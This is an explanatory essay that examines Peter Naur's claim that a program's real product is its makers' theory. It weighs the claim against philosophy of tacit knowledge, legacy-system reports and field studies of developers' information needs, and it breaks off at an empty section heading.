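# Programming as Theory Building: Can Understanding of a System Outlast the People Who Made It?

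## What did Naur claim about programs and the people who write them?

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding of the program in its makers' minds, rather than the source code. He called this understanding a theory. Code and documents carry only part of it, so a team that inherits a program without its makers lacks understanding that it cannot get by reading. The essay was based on a keynote address Naur had given in Copenhagen the year before. He wrote from experience, having helped define the programming language Algol 60 and designed a compiler for it, and he later won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

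The essay starts from two cases that Naur had experienced himself or heard about from people who had. In the first, a team he called group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code in a programming language into instructions that a particular machine can run, and it worked well. Group B used it as the starting point for a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer. Under a contract between the teams, group B received the annotated program text, full documentation, much further written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B designed ways to add the extensions and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's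 structure. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions that stayed entirely within the existing design.

Group B finished its compiler with that help. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over, without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many different kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

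This case is awkward for anyone who trusts documentation, because group B had the pages describing the relevant facilities and every reason to read them, and still did not see that they applied to its own problem. The evidence about what happened to the compiler later is weaker. It rests on one report from a member of group A, whose design had suffered, and nobody knows what the compiler would have looked like if group A had kept adding to it for a decade.

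Naur's other case is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer adapted each delivery to the customer's sensors and displays, and kept a group of programmers to install the system and find faults. They had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. To diagnose faults, they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and they could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly ran into difficulties. The producer's programmers traced these difficulties to a poor understanding of the existing documentation and resolved them easily.

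The fault finders also used the code, so the case suggests that a text is most useful to people who already understand the system. But they had also worked on the system daily for years, and Naur's description does not separate what they learned by being present at the design from what anyone might learn by spending that long with the code.

### The view he opposed

Naur argued against the notion that programming is the production of a program and certain other texts. Few people would defend this notion explicitly, but he saw it in their expectations, above all the hope that changing an existing program will be cheap. Nobody expects this of other complicated constructions. Owners hardly ever modify a car or a television set, and it is often cheaper to demolish a building and start again than to alter it. People must therefore expect program changes to be cheap because program text is easy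 to edit. But easy editing saves very little if the main cost is working out how a new demand relates to what the program already does, rather than handling the text.

Common advice at the time was to build flexibility into programs so they could handle new circumstances without modification. Naur accepted this where flexibility was easy to achieve. In general, though, somebody has to design, implement, test and describe each flexible feature, and the work is useful only if the future turns out as the designer guessed.

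Changes matter so much to Naur's argument because he saw them as part of programming from the start. He used "programming" to mean the whole activity of design and implementation, in which people match some part of an activity in the world to the symbol manipulation that a computer can carry out. The activity in the world keeps changing, so an account that explains only how the first version is made leaves out much of the subject.

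### What the holder of a theory can do

Naur used the word "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, not to mean a set of laws or hypotheses. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory if they know how to do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them, answer questions about them and argue about them. The theory can be about something as ordinary as where to put the furniture in a room. It includes knowing where general principles apply, so someone who can recite Newton's laws but does not recognise that they apply to a pendulum does not have Newton's theory in this sense.

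Naur named three abilities that a person gains by having the theory of a program, and he argued that they go beyond anything in the documents. They are easier to see with an invented example, a program that tracks the books in a town library with three branches.

A programmer who has the theory can relate the program to the world. She can say which piece of the library's work any part of the program text matches, and for any piece of that work, she can say where the program deals with it or that it does not. Most of what goes on in a library lies outside the program. Deciding what is relevant takes someone who understands both the library and the code.

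The programmer can also explain why each part is as it is. If every book has both a home branch and a present location, she can give the reasons for that arrangement and describe the alternatives that she and her colleagues rejected. Naur added that such justifications always rest in the end on the programmer's own direct knowledge. Even if she cites a design rule, she has to judge that it applies in this case.

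She can also respond well when someone asks for a change. Most of the essay's argument depends on this ability. To fit a new demand into an existing program, the programmer has to see which of the program's existing functions it resembles, and that resemblance is between aspects of the world, not between pieces of text.

Suppose the library wants to send a box of forty books to a school for one term. The program has borrowers, who may take ten books each for four weeks, receive reminders and pay fines. It also has branches, which send books to one another with a return date but no limits, reminders or fines. One programmer enters the school as a borrower and writes exceptions to remove the ten-book limit, reminders and fines and to set the due date at the end of term. Another enters the school as a fourth branch, because she knows that the designers thought of a branch as any place where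 the library's books are in somebody else's care, rather than as a building. Both versions do what the library asked, and a tester comparing their screens and letters would find no difference. A year later, the library wants a stock count for each place where it keeps books. The version with the fourth branch already counts the school's box, while the other needs one more exception.

Naur argued that many different changes to a program's text can correctly produce the same desired behaviour, but some fit the program's theory or extend it naturally, while others are unintegrated patches. Only someone who has the theory can tell them apart. He thought the same was true of judging whether a program is simple or well structured. Calling a program simple means comparing it with other programs that would have done the same job, and those exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding.

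It would have helped if the library's designers had written down what they meant by a branch, but Naur argued that no list of sentences will cover the next case. Drawing on Ryle and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he held that people recognise such similarities without being able to state criteria for them, much as they recognise a face.

Naur also wrote that, strictly speaking, people modify only programs, not theories, because someone who has the theory is already prepared for the demands that may arise. This goes too far even by his own account, since he allowed that a good change may extend the theory.

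Barn and Clark, who reappraised the essay for software engineers in 2011, doubted that a program has a single theory. They quoted the philosopher James Moor, who had argued in 1978 that nobody can obtain the theory behind a computer model just by examining the program, because the program consists of instructions, which are neither true nor false, and different ways of grouping them yield different theories. Moor used "theory" to mean a body of true or false statements, so his argument does not apply directly to Naur's sense of the word, a skill of explaining and justifying. But the doubt remains in Naur's sense too, because two people who can both answer questions about the library program may answer them differently. Naur wrote of the theory that a team possesses without explaining how its members divide it among themselves.

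### Life, death and revival

If the theory is an essential part of a program and exists only in people, then a description of the program's condition has to include those people. Naur described this in terms of program life, death and revival. A program is alive as long as a team that has its theory remains in control of it, and in particular of every modification. It dies when that team dissolves. The program may still run and produce useful results, perhaps for years. Its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory.

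Naur argued that a program can outlive its first authors if new programmers take over the theory while people who have it are still around. Reading is not enough for this. Newcomers need to work closely with those people to learn how the program fits into its wider surroundings and see how the team handles odd behaviour and requests for change. Naur compared this to learning to write or to play an instrument, where the student practises under supervision, and he wanted the training to include discussion of the limits on what the program handles in the real world. Even if the theory was always passed on this way, he expected some trouble, because new programmers differ in competence and background from those they replace.

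Naur wrote that re-establishing a program's theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Yet he also advised people to attempt revival only in exceptional situations, knowing that it is costly at best and may yield a theory that differs from the original and does not quite fit the program text. This advice implies that some kind of revival is possible. The two claims are consistent if a new team cannot recover the original programmers' theory but can, with effort, form some theory of the same text. Naur also thought that people would rarely have to work from the documentation alone, since an organisation would hardly give a dead program to a team with no knowledge of what the first team had known.

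Naur advised the new team to discard the existing program text and solve the original problem afresh. He thought this was more likely to produce a viable program, at the same or lower cost. His reason was that a new programmer who has to build a theory to fit someone else's text feels torn between loyalty to that text, with all its obscurities, and the different theory forming in his or her own mind. Naur gave no cost figures and no example of a team that had tried both working from the old text and starting afresh.

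### Methods and the status of programmers

Much of the software literature of the early 1980s dealt with programming methods, which are sets of rules that tell programmers what to do, in what order, in which notation, and with which documents at each stage. Naur concluded that there can be no right method for the main activity in programming. A theory in a person's mind has no built-in parts or order, so no fixed sequence of steps can lead to it. One objection was that science proceeds by method, but Naur replied that Paul Feyerabend and Peter Medawar had shown otherwise. Another was that methods had succeeded in practice. He replied that nobody had tested them in controlled experiments, though he had no such experiments to support his own view either. He also cited a study of five methods by C. Floyd and several co-workers, who judged it an illusion that rules applied mechanically in any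 context lead to good solutions.

Naur still thought methods were useful in education. He argued that the quality of a programmer's theory depends a good deal on familiarity with model solutions, techniques of description and verification, and ways of structuring large systems, all of which programmers can learn by studying methods. Barn and Clark read this passage as anticipating design patterns, the collections of model solutions that software engineers took up in the 1990s.

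Naur complained that the industry treated programmers as components of production, easy to replace and in need of control by rules. His example was a study by O. Oskarsson of the changes in one release of a large commercial system. The study described each modification in detail, including its background and the modules it touched, but did not consider whether the work depended on the experience of the project's 500 programmers or on how the design decisions were distributed among them. If the theory is the primary result of programming, and each programmer carries it in their mind, then programmers are not freely interchangeable. Naur wanted them to have permanent positions, a standing like that of engineers and lawyers, and an education centred on working on concrete problems under guidance.

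That recommendation depends heavily on the premise that the theory in people's heads cannot be written down. If it could be, an employer who agrees that the theory is what matters might prefer to spend the money on documenting it rather than on a permanent post.

### Maintenance, legacy systems and handover

The software industry uses the term maintenance for what Naur called modification. The final draft of the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), defines software maintenance as all the activities needed to support a software system, including planning before delivery, changes to the code, training and a help desk. It divides changes after delivery into five types. Corrective maintenance repairs faults that have appeared, and preventive maintenance repairs hidden faults before they appear. Adaptive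 maintenance keeps a program usable when its environment changes, for instance when a new operating system is introduced. Additive maintenance adds new functions. Perfective maintenance improves what is already there, such as speed, the information users get, or the ease of later changes.

An older scheme has four types of maintenance and counts new functions as perfective. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* gives the scheme's usual textbook shares as 50 percent perfective, 25 percent adaptive, 21 percent corrective and 4 percent preventive. These figures go back to studies from the early 1980s, and the overview expresses doubt that they still hold. But they date from around the time Naur was writing, and they fit his emphasis. On those numbers, most maintenance responded to new demands and circumstances, and only about a fifth corrected errors.

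A legacy system is an old program still in use that the people now maintaining it mostly did not write. Official definitions tend to focus on the technology instead of the people. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes legacy systems as "outdated or obsolete" in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). GAO reported in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) that agencies had no common definition. The Department of Defense counts a system as legacy when it is due to retire within three years, while NASA considers how critical, obsolete, costly and secure a system is. GAO picked the 11 systems most in need of modernisation from 69 that agencies put forward. The 11 were between 23 and 60 years old, and their agencies depend on them for work such as tax processing,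 health care and national security. The 24 agencies in the review planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 percent of their 2025 IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems, though nobody knows how much of that goes to legacy systems.

GAO's list of dangers includes a shortage of staff who know old programming languages such as COBOL. Naur was worried about a different loss. An agency can train someone in COBOL or pay a premium for a contractor, but knowing the language does not tell that person why a tax program treats a particular case as it does. Age doesn't decide whether a program is alive in Naur's terms either, since a sixty-year-old program with an unbroken succession of maintainers is alive, while a two-year-old one may be dead if its contractor has left.

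A handover is the planned transfer of responsibility for a program from one team to another. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard is "transition", which means moving a new or changed service, system or system component into or out of an environment. That definition covers moving the system, but on Naur's account the theory has to move as well, and this happens only if the two teams spend time working together. The compiler passed from group A to group B with advice, and later to other programmers without any.

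### Code that machines write, and networks that nobody writes

The essay has had an uneven reception. Naur reprinted it in a 1992 collection of his work, and Barn and Clark called it influential in 2011, but a 2016 blog post of the same title, *Programming as Theory Building*, called it "often-overlooked". Interest has since revived because of coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little supervision. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that if Naur was right, the agent cannot learn the theory, so the human programmer must hold it alone. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues instead that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code.

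Neural networks raise Naur's question in another form. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. In nearly all networks in use, nobody writes these numbers, and an automatic training procedure finds them by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, whose behaviour a human programmed in. He borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah to say that trained networks are "grown more than they are built". Their makers choose the general design, the data and the training procedure, and can give reasons for those choices. But no team ever had the theory of the mechanisms that come out of training, so a newcomer has nobody to learn it from. Researchers try to build such a theory afterwards, by what *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep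 Learning* (2026) describes as empirical reverse engineering. They publish catalogs of features and diagrams of circuits, the parts into which they divide a network's computation. As with group B, the question is whether other people can get the researchers' understanding from these publications. A few networks do have authors. In the early days of the field, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts set the connections of small networks by hand. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write weights directly in code, without training. On 13 tasks such as sorting and finding a greatest common divisor, the agent's networks answered every test example correctly. A fresh session of the agent, given only the task and a description of at most 200 words, then rebuilt networks that did equally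 well. These networks were tiny, and the smallest accurate ones had a median of 166 weights and other parameters. They mostly carried out algorithms that people already knew.

### Five claims

Naur still held to his account in a 2011 book of interviews. Meyer (2012), in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism*, quotes from the book with approval, but objects that Naur's case against the formal programming doctrines of his day depends on human psychology and so nobody can test it. That objection is fair to the account as a whole, but it has less force when the claims are considered separately, because Naur combined at least five that call for different kinds of evidence.

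1. The knowledge exceeds the record. People who have a program's theory know things about it that its text and documents do not contain. This is the most modest of the claims, and it would be true even if the only reason were that busy people do not write things down. Observers can check it by watching what maintainers need to know and where they find it.

2. The knowledge cannot be fully expressed. Here the gap is one of principle, and no amount of diligence would close it, because part of the theory is tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words and perhaps cannot put into words. Naur's two cases do not establish this. They show that certain documents failed certain readers.

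3. The knowledge passes through contact. Newcomers acquire a theory by working beside people who have it. That might hold even if everything could be written down, since asking a colleague may simply be quicker than reading. A test would have to compare newcomers who had such colleagues with others who had the same documents and as much time for practice.

4. Nobody can re-establish the knowledge from documents alone. One team that revived a dead program without any help from its authors, and could then explain it, justify it and change it well, would count against this. Naur could answer that the team had formed a different theory from the original one. The answer would save the letter of the claim and take away most of its practical importance.

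5. Changes made without the theory cause decay. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it has a rival. According to SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, from a standard guide to the software engineering profession, research that began in the late 1960s found that large programs grow more complex as they evolve unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. If that happens whoever makes the changes, then the ruined compiler may have suffered from ten years of additions and not from ten years of strangers. To tell the two apart, one would need programs of similar age and size, some of them still with people who have the theory and some not.

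## Can a programmer's theory be written down in principle?

The second of those claims carries the most weight. If programmers could write down everything they understand about a program, working beside them would only be a quicker way to learn it, and a careful reader could bring a dead program back. Naur's argument that they cannot takes up a few paragraphs of *Programming as Theory Building*. It goes roughly like this:

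1. A person who has a theory recognises new situations that resemble the ones it already covers.
2. Nobody can state criteria for these similarities.
3. A rule needs criteria that tell its user when to apply it. So no set of rules can express the theory.
4. So nobody can express the theory at all, and it exists only in people.

Naur didn't state the first half of step 3 in the essay, but his argument needs it. He gave the rest of steps 1 to 3 while explaining what he meant by a theory. Step 4 comes three sections later, where he wrote that the theory "could not conceivably be expressed", as though he had already shown this.

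### Ryle's regress

Some of the support comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing that certain things are true. He objected that considering a truth is itself something people do more or less intelligently, so if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin. Naur made the point in terms of rules, arguing that people can follow a rule well or badly, so if intelligence consisted in following rules, there would have to be rules for following rules, and so on without end.

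Suppose the designers of the library program had written down that a branch is any place where the library's books are in somebody else's care. A year later the library starts sending damaged books to a bookbinder. The bookbinder's shop fits the definition, but nobody can read the books there, so a new programmer has to decide whether the designers meant to count it as a branch. The designers could add a rule about repairs, but the next odd case would need another, and eventually somebody would have to judge without a rule.

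Philosophers disagree about what the regress proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a version that needs the premise that people must contemplate a truth before they can use it. Ginet denied this in 1975, arguing that a person leaving a room uses her knowledge of how the door opens when she turns the knob and pushes, without formulating that knowledge to herself. Intellectualists add that if using a truth were an action that required skill, then using a skill would be one too, and the regress would also apply to Ryle's account. Weatherson revived the argument in 2017 by starting from intelligent performance, whether or not it is intentional. People can apply the right or wrong maxim to a situation, and doing this well seems to be a kind of know-how. This version is the closest to Naur's concern, because group B had read about the right facilities but did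 not use them.

Ryle had another regress, adapted from Lewis Carroll, that fits group B even better. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from them. His teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts it but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and more premises of this kind will not help. In the same way, if group A had added a page saying that a certain facility was meant for extensions like group B's, group B would still have had to see that its extension was of that kind. Stanley has replied that such a student never really understood the premises. The makers of Naur's monitoring system similarly attributed their customers' difficulties to a poor understanding of the documentation.

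Even on the reading most favourable to Ryle, the regress shows only that a reader must bring some ability that the text does not supply. Cookery books also require this, and people still learn to cook from them. Naur's argument further requires that the missing ability be the theory of the particular program, rather than general competence in programming and some knowledge of libraries, and the regress gives no reason to believe that it is.

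### Rules, examples and texts

Naur relied on Thomas Kuhn for the first two steps. Kuhn held that students learn physics by working through exemplary problems until they see new problems as similar to those they have solved.

But textbooks contain exemplary problems as well as rules, and readers can generalise from examples without being able to say how. A book that gives no rule for recognising a pendulum can still give six worked cases, after which many students will recognise a seventh. So the fourth step does not follow from the third. In his own essay, Naur praised George Polya's books on problem solving, which offer suggestions to take up in any order but no method, and he thought the insight they lead to was highly relevant to programming. By his account, then, a reader can learn something from a book that no set of rules contains.

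Naur could reply that the student also needs supervision, as in learning an instrument. He would be partly right. A physics student can check her answer at the back of the book, while a programmer can run the program. But running it would not at first reveal that entering the school as a borrower was a poor design. Someone reading alone has nobody to tell her when a change works but does not fit. A document could provide some of this guidance by showing past changes, including designs the team rejected and why.

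The second step is also open to doubt. A designer who has seen that the school's box of books resembles a branch can usually say in what respect. But she cannot list beforehand every respect that will matter later. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, made a similar point about the letter *x* in algebra. An *x* means the same in chalk as in print and on any day of the week, though a capital *X* may mean something else, and *x* can stand for different numbers in different equations. Anyone who tries to write out all these tacit rules ends up with a list of how people have used *x* so far, which is no guide to the next use.

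Naur needs this weaker reading to be consistent. Ryle held that people can fish, make jokes and talk grammatically with intelligence without having a theory of what they are doing. Naur called the programmer's knowledge a theory, which places it among the more articulate kinds of knowledge, and he wrote that someone who has it can respond to questions with presentations of various sorts. If the programmer can put each answer into words, then only the knowledge as a whole can't be written down, because no set of answers prepared in advance will cover every question.

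### Popper's World 3

Naur remarked in passing that a theory in Ryle's sense is an example of what Karl Popper called unembodied World 3 objects, and so has a defensible philosophical standing. World 3 was Popper's name for the products of human thought, such as theories and arguments, considered independently of anyone's mental states.

This appeal to Popper is hard to reconcile with the claim that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". If the theory of the library program is a World 3 object, it still exists after the team dissolves. The team no longer grasps it, but another team might, as a mathematician might again prove a theorem whose proof everyone had forgotten. Naur could say that an unembodied object still needs some mind to hold it, but then the theory depends on minds in general and not on the original programmers. Nothing else in the essay depends on the appeal to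 Popper, and Naur's case is more coherent without it.

### Tacit knowledge and the laser builders

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which was close to Naur's, was that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the remark could mean either that people cannot tell everything at any one time or that there are things they can never tell.

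Polanyi also gave a formula for riding a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over at an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius *r* proportional to the square of the speed *v* divided by the angle:

*r* ∝ *v*² / α

A formula can correctly describe what a cyclist does, but nobody rides a bicycle by using it, and it can be useless to someone who wants to learn. Whether anyone can express a piece of knowledge is a separate question from whether a reader can acquire it from the expression, and Naur conflated the two.

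The best-known evidence on whether readers can acquire a skill from text is Collins's study of laboratories that were copying a new laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser, in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, asking each for the names of others. To check the list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed members of these laboratories in depth, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The case suited him because it is easy to tell whether a laser works.

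Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the device.

Contact was not enough either. Builders often failed after a visit and had to go back or telephone again, partly because the people they were copying did not know which features mattered. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins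 estimated that knowing such precision was unnecessary would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Secrecy complicates the result, because documents written to withhold information are a poor test of what documents can convey. The early articles were mainly claims to priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something without ever letting anyone else do it. Collins mentioned a later article with scale drawings, electrical layouts and manufacturers' part numbers, from which an American university group was trying to build a laser. The group first telephoned the authors about the tolerances, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also conceded that somebody might build a laser from published sources, and that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his thesis.

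Programs also differ from lasers in that their text contains every detail of the mechanism, and anyone can copy it perfectly for free. Group B had no trouble reproducing group A's compiler but struggled to extend it. Collins's laboratories were mostly not trying to extend the design when they copied their first lasers.

### Unsaid, bodily and collective knowledge

Almost forty years later, Collins decided that his early work had mixed up three kinds of tacit knowledge. He explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Its holders may be keeping a secret, or may not realize that the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like a cyclist's balance. Somebody could in principle spell it out, though the result might not help a learner. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins sees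 no way to build on current knowledge to make it explicit. Learners can hardly tell the three apart, because each makes them seek out someone who knows, and most skilled work involves all of them.

Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. He gave an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the connecting lead would then be too long for the laser to work. One sentence about the lead would have been enough, but at first nobody knew it was worth writing. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that in that case nobody had any knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise, and that builders who copied a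 short one were simply lucky. Similarly, two steps in a program may have to run in an order that no programmer chose or noticed. The program's text preserves that order, although it was never part of anyone's theory.

Most of the knowledge that programmers say they miss when a colleague leaves seems to be relational. In the library program, it might include why an odd delay is there (it works around a fault in an old barcode reader), or that the designers tried giving each book a single location and dropped the idea when two branches began sharing a collection. Group B's failure looks relational too, even though the facilities were in the documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a study of how physicists pass on a difficult measurement, calls this mismatched salience. An experiment has countless variables that might matter, the two parties attend to different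 ones, and neither knows what to tell or ask the other. They resolve this by watching each other work. Group A could not have guessed which of its many pages group B would fail to connect with the problem group B was working on, but it put the answer into words as soon as it saw the proposed designs.

Bodily tacit knowledge matters least. It includes typing, and Collins notes that skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned. It may also include the ability to spot a misplaced bracket at a glance. Programmers take these skills from one job to the next, so a program does not die for lack of them.

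Collective knowledge includes what librarians mean when they call a book lost, and when they think it decent to waive a fine. Collins's example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on a community's standards. A program that helps with such work needs somebody who shares those standards. In the library's case, the community is mostly the librarians, who stay when the programmers leave, so a new team can learn from them what a lost book is. The programmers' shared sense of what counts as a clean solution is more fragile, because there may be nobody else who holds it.

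Turner (2013) criticizes Collins's third category in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*. He argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social, and that Collins's evidence shows only that people acquire certain abilities by interacting with one another. If he is right, the librarians' standards are similar habits in individual librarians. Newcomers would still have to spend time with the librarians, but the group would have no knowledge beyond what its members have.

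### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, on which Naur's argument partly relies. They argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Much of their argument is linguistic. "Mary knows how to play the piano" appears to have the same structure as "Mary knows where the piano is", which requires her to know a true answer to the question of where it is. On this account, Mary knows how to play if there is some way of playing that she knows is a way she herself could play.

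The obvious objection is that such knowledge seems too easy to get. A swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows a true answer but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson's defenders reply that the pupil knows this only by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it under a practical mode of presentation. Critics such as Koethe suspect that this mode of presentation is know-how under another name. Stanley tried at one point to do without practical modes of presentation by requiring the pupil to know how she can swim in her present physical condition. Glick answered with the example of a good swimmer who loses her memory and then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before. She learns how she is able to swim but still does not know how to swim.

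Ryle's defenders also attack the linguistic argument. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Others cite evidence from languages besides English. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and a Russian verb for knowing how to do something never takes a question or a that-clause as its object. Intellectualists have replies to this too, and the dispute is still open. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that know-how is only sometimes knowledge of truths. That view would suit a programmer's theory, which combines facts about a program with skill in changing it.

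Neither Ryle's view nor Stanley and Williamson's would settle whether a programmer's theory, in Naur's sense, can be conveyed in writing. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the theory consists of truths, but a reader may still be unable to grasp them in the practical form that matters. Even if Ryle is right that the theory is not a set of truths, a reader may still acquire it by working through a text, as physics students do.

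Pavese (2015) suggests modelling practical modes of presentation on computer programs, an intellectualist proposal that helps to show where the limit lies. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that the machine can already carry out, so it is useless to a machine that cannot perform them. Similarly, a description of the library program can give a theory only to a reader who can make the judgements it calls for.

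Naur's claim therefore survives as a claim about completeness. No document written in advance can prepare every reader for every later demand, because its writer would have to foresee both the demands and which resemblances each reader will miss. This is weaker than saying nobody can express the theory, and it does not make revival from documents "strictly impossible". A competent team with the program text, a good record of past changes and people who know the library's work might still build an adequate theory. But the weaker claim explains why a diligent team can document its program at length and still leave out a sentence its successors need. Collins says that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time", and they usually discover which bit is missing when somebody asks.

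## What do maintainers need that code and documents do not tell them?

Programmers often interrupt one another with questions about code, and researchers can study those questions to learn what information programmers lack. Such studies can test Naur's most modest claim, that programmers know more than the code and documents record. Two field studies at Microsoft in the 2000s support this claim, but they show less clearly how much of that knowledge was unwritten and how much was in documents that nobody opened.

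In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed Microsoft's developers twice and interviewed eleven of them between the surveys. In the first survey, 104 software engineers rated 19 possible problems. The most common was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, which 66 percent agreed was a serious problem for them. In more detailed questions about rationale, 82 percent agreed that it took a lot of effort to understand why code was implemented the way it was, 73 percent to tell whether it was a temporary workaround, and 62 percent to understand what it was trying to accomplish. These figures include people who agreed only somewhat, and fewer than one in five of the developers invited to each survey replied.

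The interviewees could talk in detail, without notes, about their product's architecture, its history and who owned which part. They had recorded most of this knowledge only in whiteboard sketches, if at all. One developer described tracing a fault into code someone else owned. He asked a colleague who was working on that code about the reasons behind it, made a change, and found that the change would not work. The colleague then told him that the problem was in something a third developer was working on, but that developer was at lunch. Later the three discussed how the feature should behave, and the third developer took over the fault.

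In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers at the same company for about 90 minutes each. They recorded what information the developers looked for, where they looked and whether they found it, and sorted the searches into 21 types. Venolia (2010) gives the counts in *The Next IDE*. Colleagues were the most common source, with 83 of 302 recorded uses, against 38 for documentation and specifications together. Developers looked 18 times for the reason code was implemented as it was. They found it five times, put the search off or gave up eight times, and were still looking the other five times when the session ended.

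These figures overstate how often developers never find an answer, because a search they put off may succeed the next morning when a colleague replies to an email. But the figures do show that developers depended on their colleagues so much that they often had to leave a task when the only person who knew the answer was unavailable.

When a developer asks a colleague, though, the answer may still be written down somewhere. LaToza and colleagues found that design documents were on internal websites without a usable search, and that developers did not trust them to match the code. Neither study checked whether the documents that developers left unopened contained the answers they got from colleagues.

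Developers' accounts of their own habits are better evidence that some knowledge never reached paper. One developer whom Ko and colleagues watched complained that long design meetings ended in agreement, but "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". LaToza and colleagues found that developers who got an answer from a colleague very rarely wrote it down for the next person. Adding a comment meant checking the code out and in again, perhaps with a review and a run of the tests. Some interviewees also felt that they did not know enough to put a permanent explanation into the code, or feared that signing one would make them the expert on it. So Naur's modest claim holds, but much of the gap has ordinary causes and consists of things that somebody could have written in a sentence.

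### What the code does, why, and what it answers to

During one session, a developer shouted across the hall to ask whether "B" was not a legal letter in a licence key. Suppose the program rejects any key that contains a B. Anyone who can read the code can find that out, but they can't learn from the code whether the company has ever issued keys with a B, and the program has to match that fact. They also can't learn why a programmer left the letter out. It may have been a mistake, or customers may have kept confusing B with 8.

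In principle, a reader can learn everything about what the code does by reading and running it, but in practice this can be very hard. The developers failed most often, in 61 percent of searches, when they were trying to find which code had caused a program's present state. The answer was in the program and its execution, but the cause of a fault can be far from its symptom, and developers had to work back from symptom to cause with guesses and a debugger. Ko and colleagues thought that tools for recording a failure as it happens would help a great deal. A better tool could therefore solve much of this problem without anyone who remembers the design.

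Tools can help less with the reasons behind code. Code contains the option its authors chose, but usually no trace of the ones they rejected. When the developers found a variable with an odd value, they needed to know whether the designer had foreseen that value and decided to ignore it, or had overlooked it. The code can be identical in both cases. Old versions and bug reports sometimes held a hint, and some developers checked them before looking for the author.

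Developers could more easily find out what the program was supposed to do, and only 15 percent of those searches failed. One developer checked a specification to see which languages a certain key should appear in, and others asked someone. Many of the people who know what a program should do are its users or the colleagues who plan the product, and they don't all leave when the programmers do.

Ko and colleagues recorded developers asking what a proposed change would imply, which is the closest they came to recording the ability to respond well to a request for change. Developers took this question to colleagues more than any other design question, and they got an answer in all 14 searches. This fits Naur's picture of a living program, but the researchers did not investigate whether the answers were right. Naur's group B had also been satisfied with its designs until group A saw them.

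### How engineers use documents

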